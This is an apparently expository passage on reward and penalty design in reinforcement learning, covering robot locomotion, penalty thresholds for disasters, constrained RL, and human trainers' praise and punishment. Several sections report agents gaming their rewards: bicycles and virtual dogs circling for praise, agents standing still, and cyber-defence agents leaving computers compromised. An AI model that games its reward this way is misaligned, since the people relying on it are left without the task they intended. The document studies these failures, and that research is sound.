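A reward for constant speed can also discourage useful behaviour. For example, a robot may need to slow down before jumping over a gap, but it loses tracking reward if it does. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) instead gave the ANYmal robot a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The robot earned the task reward only during the last second, in proportion to 1 / (1 + d²), where d is its distance from the target. The penalties applied throughout, but the robot could choose a slower or gentler route without losing task reward, as long as it arrived in time.

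For a robot that can already walk, this removes the conflict between the task and the penalties. But it makes training harder for one that is still learning to walk, which incurs penalties immediately and receives no reward until the end. Rudin and colleagues therefore added a reward for moving towards the target, and removed it once the task reward had reached half its maximum.

The robots then learned to stand still for most of the episode and sprint at the end, because discounting gives later penalties less weight. With 50 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, delaying a penalty by four seconds reduces its weight to 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Waiting doesn't reduce the task reward, because that always comes in the last second. Rudin and colleagues corrected this with another penalty for standing still, which applied whenever the robot was more than half a metre from the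 target and moving at less than 0.1 m/s.

Rudin and colleagues compared their method with speed tracking and with a version that gave the same distance reward throughout the episode. The table shows the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated attempts.

| Terrain | Speed tracking | Distance reward throughout | Distance reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
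| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of reward timing, because both policies had the same target and distance formula. A robot that earns the distance reward throughout loses some of it with every pause or detour, which may be why it failed on the obstacles. The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat, since Rudin and colleagues didn't tune the other version any further. The new method was less reliable to train, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

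### A parkour robot that stopped in front of obstacles

In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a 90 cm tall humanoid that climbs and vaults over boxes. When they trained it from scratch on stepping stones and narrow beams, it tended to stop in front of them. They attribute this to the risk of falling, not to penalties on motion. A fall can end the episode and all further rewards, so a robot that isn't yet good at crossing may collect more reward by waiting.

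According to Chen and colleagues, the robot never overcame this with the usual bell-shaped tracking reward alone. Others have solved the problem by rewarding robots for approaching a goal, but this robot could not measure its position. Chen and colleagues instead added a bonus of 1.5 whenever its forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. With a command of 1 m/s, the robot gets the full bonus at 0.3 m/s. The tracking reward, which has a maximum of 2, would be worth only 0.28 at that speed with the curve from the earlier example. The robot can therefore earn a substantial reward while crossing a beam slowly, and the tracking reward still gives it a reason to speed up afterwards.

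The finished system crossed both the stepping stones and the beam in 99.9% of 500 simulated trials. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, but they did not try removing the bonus. Atanassov and colleagues tested how they sampled footsteps and what the robot could sense, but not whether the penalties should start at zero.

This is common in engineering reports, whose main purpose is to present a robot that works. These reports are good evidence that a combination of rewards, penalties and training methods can succeed, often on real hardware. Several groups also ran into the same problem on different robots, so standing still is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulator. But when a designer changes several things at once, it's unclear which of them mattered. The most direct evidence for gradual penalties is still the Solo12 comparison, with three runs per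 version.

### A contest where standing still earned too much

Generous rewards can also teach a robot to stand still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest in which 425 teams trained a simulated person with a prosthetic leg to walk at changing speeds. In the final round, each step earned 10 points, minus the squared speed error and a small penalty for muscle effort. The episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the person fell. With a target of 1.25 m/s, standing still earned 10 − 1.25² = 8.44 points per step before the effort penalty, so standing still for the whole episode would score roughly 8,400 out of 10,000.

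Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth with 9,939 points, found that agents trained on this reward learned to stand still. He multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing earned −2 while walking at the right speed still earned 10. Moving at just 0.14 m/s in the right direction now earned slightly more than zero.

Ljungström then added penalties for walking with straight knees, crossing the legs and facing the wrong way. Trials with positive rewards had gone badly because the agents pursued those rewards at the expense of the real task, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. An agent can't accumulate points by avoiding a penalty, so the penalties gave it nothing to exploit. They also didn't make standing attractive, because standing already had a negative reward and good walking a large positive one. Ljungström thought the penalties had sped up learning by ruling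 out bad postures, but had probably also limited exploration and prevented the agent from finding better gaits.

Other teams also changed the balance. The third-place team subtracted 8 from every reward and divided the result by 10, because learning had been much slower when all the rewards were positive. This reduced the reward for standing from 84% of the reward for perfect walking to 22%.

The team in sixth place started with a milder reward and made it stricter later. For the first seven hours, standing earned 0 and walking at the right speed earned 1. After that, any step that scored below 9.5 under the contest's rules earned −1, and better steps could earn up to 1. An agent that began with the stricter reward would have received −1 for both standing and most clumsy walking, so it would have had little to guide it. In 100 test runs, the two-stage reward raised the average score from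 8,355 to 9,098 and reduced the share of runs with a fall from 36% to 21%. The team tested both stages together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from starting with the milder reward.

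## Dangerous states: how large a penalty must be

Several of the walking robots learned better when their penalties started small, but a small penalty can be a mistake when the agent must avoid a disaster, because taking the risk may then give it a higher total reward. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and a shortcut saves 8 steps but carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the penalty for the disaster is p, the shortcut adds an average penalty of 0.05p and avoids a penalty of 8. The safe route is therefore better only if p is greater than 8 / 0.05 = 160.

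The less likely the disaster, the larger the penalty has to be. The threshold is 800 at a 1% risk, 8,000 at 0.1%, and 8 million at one in a million. The shortcut saves 8 steps on every trip, so a rare penalty has to outweigh the savings from many trips. The threshold depends on the difference in risk between the two routes. If the safe route has a 1% risk of its own, the shortcut adds only 4 percentage points, and the original threshold of 160 rises to 200.

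The penalty also determines how long a detour the agent will take to avoid risks in the rest of the task. With p = 160, it accepts up to 1.6 extra steps to avoid a 1% risk, and with p = 8,000 it accepts up to 80. A designer who raises the penalty to prevent one rare disaster may therefore get an agent that takes long detours around small risks elsewhere.

### When any large enough penalty works

The exact size of the penalty matters much less if the agent can avoid disaster with certainty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of such a task. In the constrained version, the agent looks for the highest return among policies that never fail. In the penalised version, it can use any policy but receives a penalty of p if it fails. The paper proves that both versions have the same best policies when p is above a finite threshold.

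The proof assumes that every action has a fixed result, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. It also assumes a limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. For example, a robot that has just driven off a ledge can no longer avoid crashing, but it hasn't yet hit the ground.

Every larger penalty also works, because raising p lowers the return of unsafe policies but doesn't affect safe policies, which never incur the penalty. The best safe policy therefore still has a higher return than every unsafe one.

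Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward at a rate of 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 units from the near edge. If it drives over the near edge instead, it gains reward at a rate of 1 while it falls for 1 unit, then breaks. Without discounting, the total reward before any penalty is −5 for crossing the shelf and 1 for falling, so the penalty for breaking must exceed 6 to make crossing the better choice.

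Discounting weakens the penalty, because the penalty comes only at the end of the fall. If discounting multiplies a reward t units away by e^(−t), the threshold is 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit, 13.7 for 2 units and 295 for 5 units, since discounting leaves less than 1% of a penalty 5 units away. An agent that discounts four times as steeply needs a penalty of 27 even for a fall of 1 unit.

In a task with separate steps, the threshold is roughly

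p = (A − B) / γᵀ,

where A is the most a doomed agent can collect before it fails, B is the lowest value of any state from which it can stay safe, and T is the longest time it can take to fail. This is a cautious estimate, and a smaller penalty is often enough. Designers rarely know all the quantities in the formula, but it does suggest penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure. Massiani and colleagues recommend this because the agent then has less time to collect rewards, and discounting shrinks the penalty less.

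The rest of the reward function also affects the threshold. In another of their examples, a simulated satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite earns a reward only when it is at rest at its target height, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near that height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to be saved. If it is instead penalised for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty for failing has to be 136. Staying safe can then bring such large penalties that failing becomes attractive, as falling into the pit did in the grid world when each step was heavily penalised.

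*Safe Value Functions* treats failure as a single event. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), the agent instead receives a penalty of c at every step after a failure, forever. If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, comparing the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one gives

c > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

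With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough. Applied at every step forever, it is equivalent, after discounting, to a single penalty of 10.6.

These guarantees no longer hold when every policy carries some risk, because the best policy can keep changing as the penalty grows. They also don't help a designer who wants to allow a certain amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent is allowed to take a rewarding but unsafe action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, it makes no difference how often the agent takes the action, so nothing leads it to the permitted 10%.

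### Setting the penalty automatically

A designer could also look for a penalty that minimises the risk of disaster whatever the agent's other rewards are. This threshold, the *Minmax penalty*, depends on two properties of the environment. Its *diameter* D is the longest average time that a policy can take to reach an exit, counting only policies that are certain to reach one eventually. Its *controllability* C is the smallest difference, above zero, that the choice between two policies can make to the risk. If all other rewards lie between R_min and R_max, and this range includes zero, a penalty is large enough when it exceeds

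(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

Suppose the shortcut takes 2 steps and the safe route 10, and these are the only two policies. Rewards then lie between −1 and 0, D is 10 and C is 0.05, so the formula gives 200. This result is higher than the 160 from the first calculation because the formula has to cover every set of rewards within that range.

An agent usually knows neither D nor C. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe moves. The penalty adjusts during training, and the designer has no extra setting to tune.

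This difference can replace (R_max − R_min) × D, because the return depends on the rewards and how long the agent collects them. But the rule doesn't divide by C, so it may set too small a penalty when the risk is low. In the shortcut example, accurate estimates lie between about −10 and 0, which gives a penalty of 10. The shortcut then has an average return of −2.5, including the risk, compared with −10 for the safe route. The penalty may rise during training, because an accident can lower the lowest estimate and so raise the penalty for the next accident.

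In earlier experiments with learned penalties of this kind, an agent crossed a grid containing lava and sometimes slipped, which made it move at random. When it never slipped, a fairly small penalty kept it out of the lava. As the probability of slipping rose towards 0.5, the learned penalty grew and the agent chose longer, safer routes. But it also fell in more often, because it started right next to the lava.

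A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot learned with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, and crashed far less often with the learned penalty than with plain TRPO or with two methods that set a separate limit on collisions. Its returns were lower because the reward for moving towards the goal favoured direct, riskier routes.

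### What a very large penalty does to learning

A learning agent has to estimate the effect of a penalty from a limited number of trips, so an enormous penalty that works in theory can be harder to learn from. A 5% risk with a penalty of 160 and a 0.1% risk with a penalty of 8,000 both give an average loss of 8 per trip, but the standard deviation between trips is 35 in the first case and 253 in the second. Estimating the average to within 8 therefore takes about 20 trips in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

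A policy-gradient agent has the same difficulty, because one accident can dominate a batch of experience and the next batch may contain none. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights can make updates more variable and agents overcautious. Large weights can also make values harder for the network to estimate, as the shifted rewards did in the cyber-defence experiments.

Some algorithms reward the agent for entropy, and this reward competes with the penalty. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), increasing this reward eventually overcomes any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with it. The paper also warns that very high penalties may make the calculations unstable when the agent estimates values with an approximation, such as a neural network.

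A larger penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent keep a greater distance from danger, either. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), PPO agents had to avoid pillars that they could only partly observe. In ten runs for each value, raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 or 10 widened the gap between the agents and the pillars only partially and unreliably. A reward that depended on the distance to the pillar produced a safety margin in every run. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't hit a pillar incurs no collision penalty, however close it passes.

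Penalties can also lead an agent to neglect its task. *RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for breaking rules along the way. When the agents received only the penalties, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing useful broke no rules. The paper recommends penalising only actions, not failures to act, and pairing each penalty with a reward for following the rule. Removing that reward made learning slower and less stable.

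### A sudden drop in SafeLife

Ideally, a designer could raise a penalty until the agent was safe enough, without stopping it from doing its job. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to find such a penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent has to create patterns, remove them or reach an exit, and it is penalised for disturbing other patterns.

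In the removal task, the penalty's weight hardly mattered below about 0.35. Above that, the agents quickly got worse at removing patterns. Their side effects fell to almost nothing only at still higher weights, so at the weights in between the agents were less useful but still unsafe, and no setting gave a good compromise.

The creation task was harder because other patterns were in the way. The combined score gave up to 75 points for the task and 25 for speed, and subtracted 200 times the measured side effects, so a side-effect measure of 0.5 cancelled a perfect performance. Changing the penalty produced agents with fairly high rewards or few side effects, but never both. Every agent scored worse than an agent that did nothing, which would have scored zero.

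In the navigation task, the agents could pass through a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but no agent reliably learned to choose the yellow region. A larger penalty gives agents a stronger reason to avoid damage, but it doesn't help them recognise which patterns are fragile, and these agents probably needed that help more.

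### Larger and smaller penalties in a computer network

*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) compared several penalty scales in a simulated company network of 13 computers. The defending agent lost 0.1 or 1 per step for each computer the intruder controlled, depending on the computer's importance, and 10 when the intruder disrupted a critical server. The agent also lost 1 for restoring a computer to a clean state, because this interrupted people's work.

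They trained 15 PPO agents with each set of rewards against each of two intruders. B-line had the network's layout and headed for the server, while Meander explored each part of the network before moving on. The table shows average scores over 100 steps. All scores use the original penalties, whatever rewards the agents learned from. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Rewards during training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
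|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only penalties of 1 and 10 multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Original, plus 0.1 for steps without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Original, plus 1 for steps without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |

Against B-line, the agents ended up with similar scores whatever the penalties. They learned fastest at first with the two sets of larger penalties, and slowest when all penalties were a tenth of their original size. Against Meander, two of the changes more than doubled the losses.

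Dividing every penalty by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, so the poor result against Meander must come from the learning process. Bates and colleagues suggest that the smaller penalties gave the agents too weak a signal. The entropy reward may also have contributed, since its weight stayed the same while the penalties shrank.

Multiplying only the larger penalties changes the task. The penalty for a compromised user computer stayed at 0.1 per step, but the penalty for restoring it presumably rose from 1 to 10. Restoring it would then be worthwhile only if it would otherwise stay compromised for 100 steps, a whole episode. The scores fit the idea that agents trained on the changed penalties left these computers compromised. In the second half of each episode, they lost about 0.5 per step, roughly the penalty for five compromised user computers, while agents trained on the original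 penalties lost 0.16. B-line probably attacked fewer user computers on its way to the server, so neglecting them would have mattered less.

Adding positive rewards made little difference. The small bonus slightly improved the average score against B-line, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. It also made results more consistent against B-line and less consistent against Meander. The agents didn't exploit the bonus by avoiding scans that might reveal an intruder, which could have made the network look clean.

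Using a faster version of this network, Bates and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained with the original penalties to agents trained with a simple reward of +1 for each step in which the intruder had compromised no computers beyond its starting area. B-line disrupted the critical server 0.03 times per episode against agents trained with the original penalties, compared with 0.28 times against those trained with the simple reward. But it gained high-level access to the company's other important servers 21.8 times per episode against the agents trained with the original penalties, compared with 1.3 times against the others.

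The penalty of 10 therefore kept the server from being disrupted but left other machines less protected. Bates and colleagues suggest that the agents may have found it best to keep the intruder stuck near its target, which would be unacceptable in a real network. The agents with the simple reward restored computers less often (66 times per episode instead of 86), even though they received no penalty for restoring them. They mostly restored user computers, which stopped the intruder earlier.

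### Letting a cost limit set the penalty

Designers often find it easier to say how much risk is acceptable than how large a penalty should be. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, they keep the cost of unsafe events separate from the reward and set a limit d on its average. The most common approach, the *Lagrangian method*, multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward. After each round of training, the software updates the weight:

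λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

Here J_c is the measured average cost and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. If each disaster counts as a cost of 1, λ is the penalty for a disaster.

Suppose the designer of the shortcut task allows a disaster on 2% of trips, and η is 100. While λ is below 160, the agent takes the shortcut every time. The risk is then 5%, so λ rises by 100 × 0.03 = 3 with each update. Above 160, the agent always takes the safe route, the risk is zero, and λ falls by 2 with each update. In the long run, the agent takes the shortcut 40% of the time, which gives an average risk of 2%. But at any moment the risk is either 5% or zero, so the final agent's safety depends on when training stops.

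The swings get larger if the agent is slow to change its behaviour. If it responds 20 updates after λ crosses 160, λ swings between 120 and 220. Reducing η to 10 narrows the range to 156–166, but if λ starts at zero, it then needs more than 500 updates to reach 160, and the agent takes the shortcut on every trip until then.

A policy that chose the shortcut at random 40% of the time would meet the limit without any swings. But that policy is optimal only when the penalty is 160, and at 160 every other mixture is equally good. The Lagrangian method can therefore find the right penalty without reliably finding the right policy. The same problem arises in Massiani and colleagues' example of an agent that may take an unsafe action 10% of the time.

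Instead of adjusting λ, a designer can keep a fixed weight ρ and penalise only the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* notes that the shape of this penalty matters. A squared penalty barely rises just above the limit, so the agent still gains by exceeding it slightly. For example, if each extra unit of cost brings 3 units of reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by 3 / (2ρ). This excess is 0.15 when ρ is 10 and 0.015 when ρ is 100, and no finite weight removes it entirely. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit avoid this problem, but only under further conditions.

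A fixed weight also has to suit the units in which the designer measures the cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), agents explored an environment as widely as possible while limiting how often they fell into holes. When the cost of a hole was lower, the weight had to be higher to give similar results, since only the product of the two affects the agent.

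In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) apply cost limits to offline agents, which learn only from recordings. They treat the problem as a game in which one side improves the policy and the other adjusts the penalty against it. They prove that the result is close to optimal if the learning algorithm is good enough, and report good results even with tight limits.

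If the limit is zero, the Lagrangian method loses much of its advantage. The measured cost can't fall below zero, so λ can never fall. It rises until the accidents stop, and then acts as a fixed penalty. When the agent can avoid failure with certainty, a large enough constant penalty gives the same best policies as the constraint, and may be easier to learn from. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym in which agents trained with penalties did better than those trained with CPO, a well-known constrained method. In the Safety Gym test of the learned penalty, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO both had a cost limit of zero, and both still crashed fairly often.

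## Human trainers: praise, punishment and agents that go in circles

A designer who writes a reward function can work out beforehand what it will encourage, but a person who rewards or punishes an agent by hand decides move by move and probably doesn't think about discounted sums. Household robots may need this kind of teaching, because most owners can't program a reward function.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, automatically gave Sophie a penalty of 1 and restarted the task. The trainers could communicate with Sophie only by using the mouse to send a number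 between −1 and 1, which Sophie treated as the reward in ordinary Q-learning.

All but one of the trainers succeeded. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Others may have stopped punishing because Sophie didn't visibly react. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that praise and punishment were more balanced when trainers could also reward the robot itself. This suggests that some of the praise was meant to encourage Sophie rather than to judge her last action.

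Trainers also rewarded actions that Sophie had not taken yet. They could attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, presumably to make Sophie pick it up next. The Q-learning update credited these rewards to the action Sophie had just taken.

### Punishment as a request to go back

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, examined how trainers use praise and punishment differently. In one version of the game, a reward below −0.25 lowered the Q-value as usual and also made Sophie reverse its last action if possible. For example, Sophie put down flour it had just picked up. It could not reverse an action such as adding eggs to the bowl.

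In an online experiment, 97 people trained either the ordinary Sophie or the one that reversed its actions. The table shows the averages.

| | Ordinary version | With reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in the whole session | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 48 | 42 |

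The difference in total actions could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The reversal rule probably helped because a penalty alone shows that an action was bad but not what to do instead. Reversing the action is often reasonable in a kitchen where the robot can undo most of what it does, but it would be less useful where mistakes are permanent.

### The profit of a circle

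Praise causes more serious trouble when an agent can earn it repeatedly without finishing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. As mentioned earlier, the agent rode in circles because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and was not penalised for moving away.

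An agent can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer but loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away, so each lap earns 40 points. Without discounting, the agent matches the direct route after 25 laps and can keep earning points. With a bonus of 1,000 points for arriving, it would need only 50 laps to match the direct route.

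If the agent also loses p points for every metre it moves away, a lap earns 40 − 40p points. Circling still earns 4 points per lap at p = 0.9, but nothing at p = 1. At p = 1, the reward is potential-based shaping, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential. With discounting, the shaping formula gives 1,000 points in total for either circling forever or riding to the goal, so a separate reward for arriving makes the goal the better choice.

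A heavier penalty would also stop the circling, but it would discourage useful detours. At p = 2, an agent that moves 10 metres away to get around an obstacle loses 20 points and earns back only 10 when it makes up the distance.

### Why short-sighted agents did better

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the *positive circuits* problem and argue that human trainers are especially likely to cause it. They checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the car in MountainCar. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

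If a trainer gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, an agent next to the goal may do better by stepping back and forth than by finishing, as with the perfect discriminator in imitation learning. To prevent this, the last step has to earn more than 1.4 points with a discount factor of 0.7, 4.7 with 0.9 and almost 50 with 0.99. Without discounting, no reward for finishing is large enough. With a discount factor of zero, only the next reward counts, so the agent steps forward for 1 point rather than back for 0.

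Knox and Stone first tested this in MountainCar. They used records of 19 trainers to build a model of each one that predicted how the trainer would reward any action. New agents then learned from these predictions for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. With no discounting, the agents ended up with the worst possible result under all 19 models, and with a discount factor of 0.99 they did so under 18. Many did well at first and then suddenly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five went in circles.

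The agents had learned from the praise. Under every model, they collected more predicted reward per episode with a discount factor of 1 than with 0, although they did worse at the task. As in the grid world with a reward for staying alive, the unwanted behaviour earned the higher return.

However, these trainers had originally taught short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained agents in real time. The agents moved around a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each trainer had an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps.

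Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Sophie's moderate discount factor of 0.75 may explain why so much praise did little harm.

About two-thirds of the trainers gave mostly praise. Yet 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained at least one circuit that earned the agent a net reward, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished. A trainer can therefore be strict overall and still reward the agent for repeating one small circuit.

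Some trainers seem to have adapted. Those whose agents reached the goal gave less praise relative to punishment when the discount factor was higher, and one trainer whose agent had a factor of 0.9 wrote that only the punishment key worked. But this pattern could also have arisen because trainers who kept praising a far-sighted agent failed and so were left out of the comparison.

A short-sighted agent, which considers only the next reward, learns which moves the trainer approves of but not what they are for. If something blocks its usual route, it can't use the value of the goal to plan another. Turning all human feedback into penalties would give a far-sighted agent an incentive to finish the task, but Knox and Stone rejected this because they wanted a method that also worked for tasks without a goal.

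Knox and Stone (2014) later found that far-sighted agents could learn well from people if the task didn't end at the goal. An agent that returns to the start and carries on no longer gives up future praise by reaching the goal.

In the same article, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, praise still caused problems after this change when the agent updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones. This may be because praise raises the nearby estimates first and makes familiar places look better than unexplored ones, the opposite of what optimistic initialisation does.

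### The dog that stayed on the path

Generous praise is only part of the explanation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people use feedback to show a learner which actions are right, and expect it to work out the intended behaviour. A learner that instead tries to collect as much positive feedback as possible may behave quite differently.

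They tested this with a virtual dog in a yard of nine squares. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the house in the top right corner by going up twice and then right twice. The other four squares were a garden it had to avoid. If the trainer gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one, the dog can keep earning points by walking in a loop. It goes up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Leaving the garden counts as a right move, so each lap has four right moves and two wrong ones and earns 2 points.

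In the first experiment, each participant saw 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. Participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). On average, the six moves in the loop earned a total of 1.20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the feedback of 38 of the 39 participants led a reward-maximising dog into some loop.

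Praise didn't outweigh punishment here. Feedback averaged −0.03 across all participants and moves, which was not significantly different from zero. The loops came from which moves people rewarded. One large group rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another rewarded almost any move along the path, including moves away from the house, so a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth.

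Ho and colleagues checked whether the participants had assumed that dogs feel a scolding more strongly than praise, which could make a loop with a positive total unpleasant. They asked whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 participants thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises. By their own judgements, 36 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. A follow-up with 80 people gave similar results whether the scale used only physical feedback, such as shocks and treats, or only words.

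People may reward each step at first and stop once the learner has mastered it. To test this, Ho and colleagues programmed a virtual dog to improve over several game days whatever the trainer did. After two perfect days, the six-move loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days in another version, the total was 0.19, too close to zero to be clearly positive. People do reduce their praise, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but after those seven days they still gave an average reward of 0.43 for a correct step along the path.

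In the last three studies, 540 people taught agents that actually learned from their feedback. Four kinds of agent maximised reward, and two treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. In one study, the agent was presented as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog, and had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Each agent had ten days, with up to ten steps per day.

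All the agents generally learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably finished the task. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth without entering the house. A simulated trainer was able to teach the task to all six kinds of agent, so it was not too hard for the reward maximisers. The trainer gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path, did not praise earlier steps, and punished moves backwards or into the garden.

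Agents that were better at maximising reward were often harder to teach. In the first of these studies, people had less success teaching agents that planned ahead using a map than agents that learned only by trial and error. Optimistic agents also did worse than neutral ones, because optimism helped them find the loops that earned them net reward.

The trainers did not reduce their praise more for reward maximisers than for the other agents, even when the dog kept turning back at the door. In Knox and Stone's experiment, by contrast, the trainers may have adapted. Ho and colleagues' sessions were much shorter, at most 100 steps, so some trainers might have changed their approach with more time. Relying on this still seems risky.

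People also seem to interpret punishment as a message when they observe or receive it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

### Treating feedback as evidence

The successful agents in Ho and colleagues' studies started with a set of possible policies and updated the probability of each after every response from the trainer. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to a move being right or wrong, and trainers praise 90% of right moves and 10% of wrong ones. Praising the move once raises the odds that it is right to 9 to 1, and praising it again raises them to 81 to 1. Further praise keeps raising the odds but gives the agent no incentive to go back and repeat the move.

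Similarly, the Advise method in *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats feedback as labels for right and wrong actions instead of converting it into rewards. It works well even when feedback is rare or inconsistent.

This approach can also use silence, which an ordinary reinforcement learner would count as a reward of zero. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, point out that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of right moves but punishes only 10% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 20% of right moves and 90% of wrong ones, so if right and wrong moves were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the move was wrong. Silence from a trainer who punishes 80% of wrong moves and praises only 10% of right ones means the move was probably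 right.

Loftin and colleagues developed one algorithm that uses a known trainer's strategy and another that infers the strategy while learning the task. For example, the second algorithm can observe how often the trainer stays silent after moves that the agent is already fairly sure are right. In user studies, people used a variety of strategies, and interpreting silence correctly could significantly speed up learning. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that all trainers give feedback in the same way.

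### Feedback that depends on how good the agent already is

A trainer's standards can also change during training. The trainer may praise a clumsy attempt early on, then criticise the same attempt once the agent can do better. These responses contradict each other if the agent treats feedback as a fixed reward for each action, but they make sense if the trainer is comparing the action with what the agent usually does. The advantage in policy-gradient learning measures this comparison.

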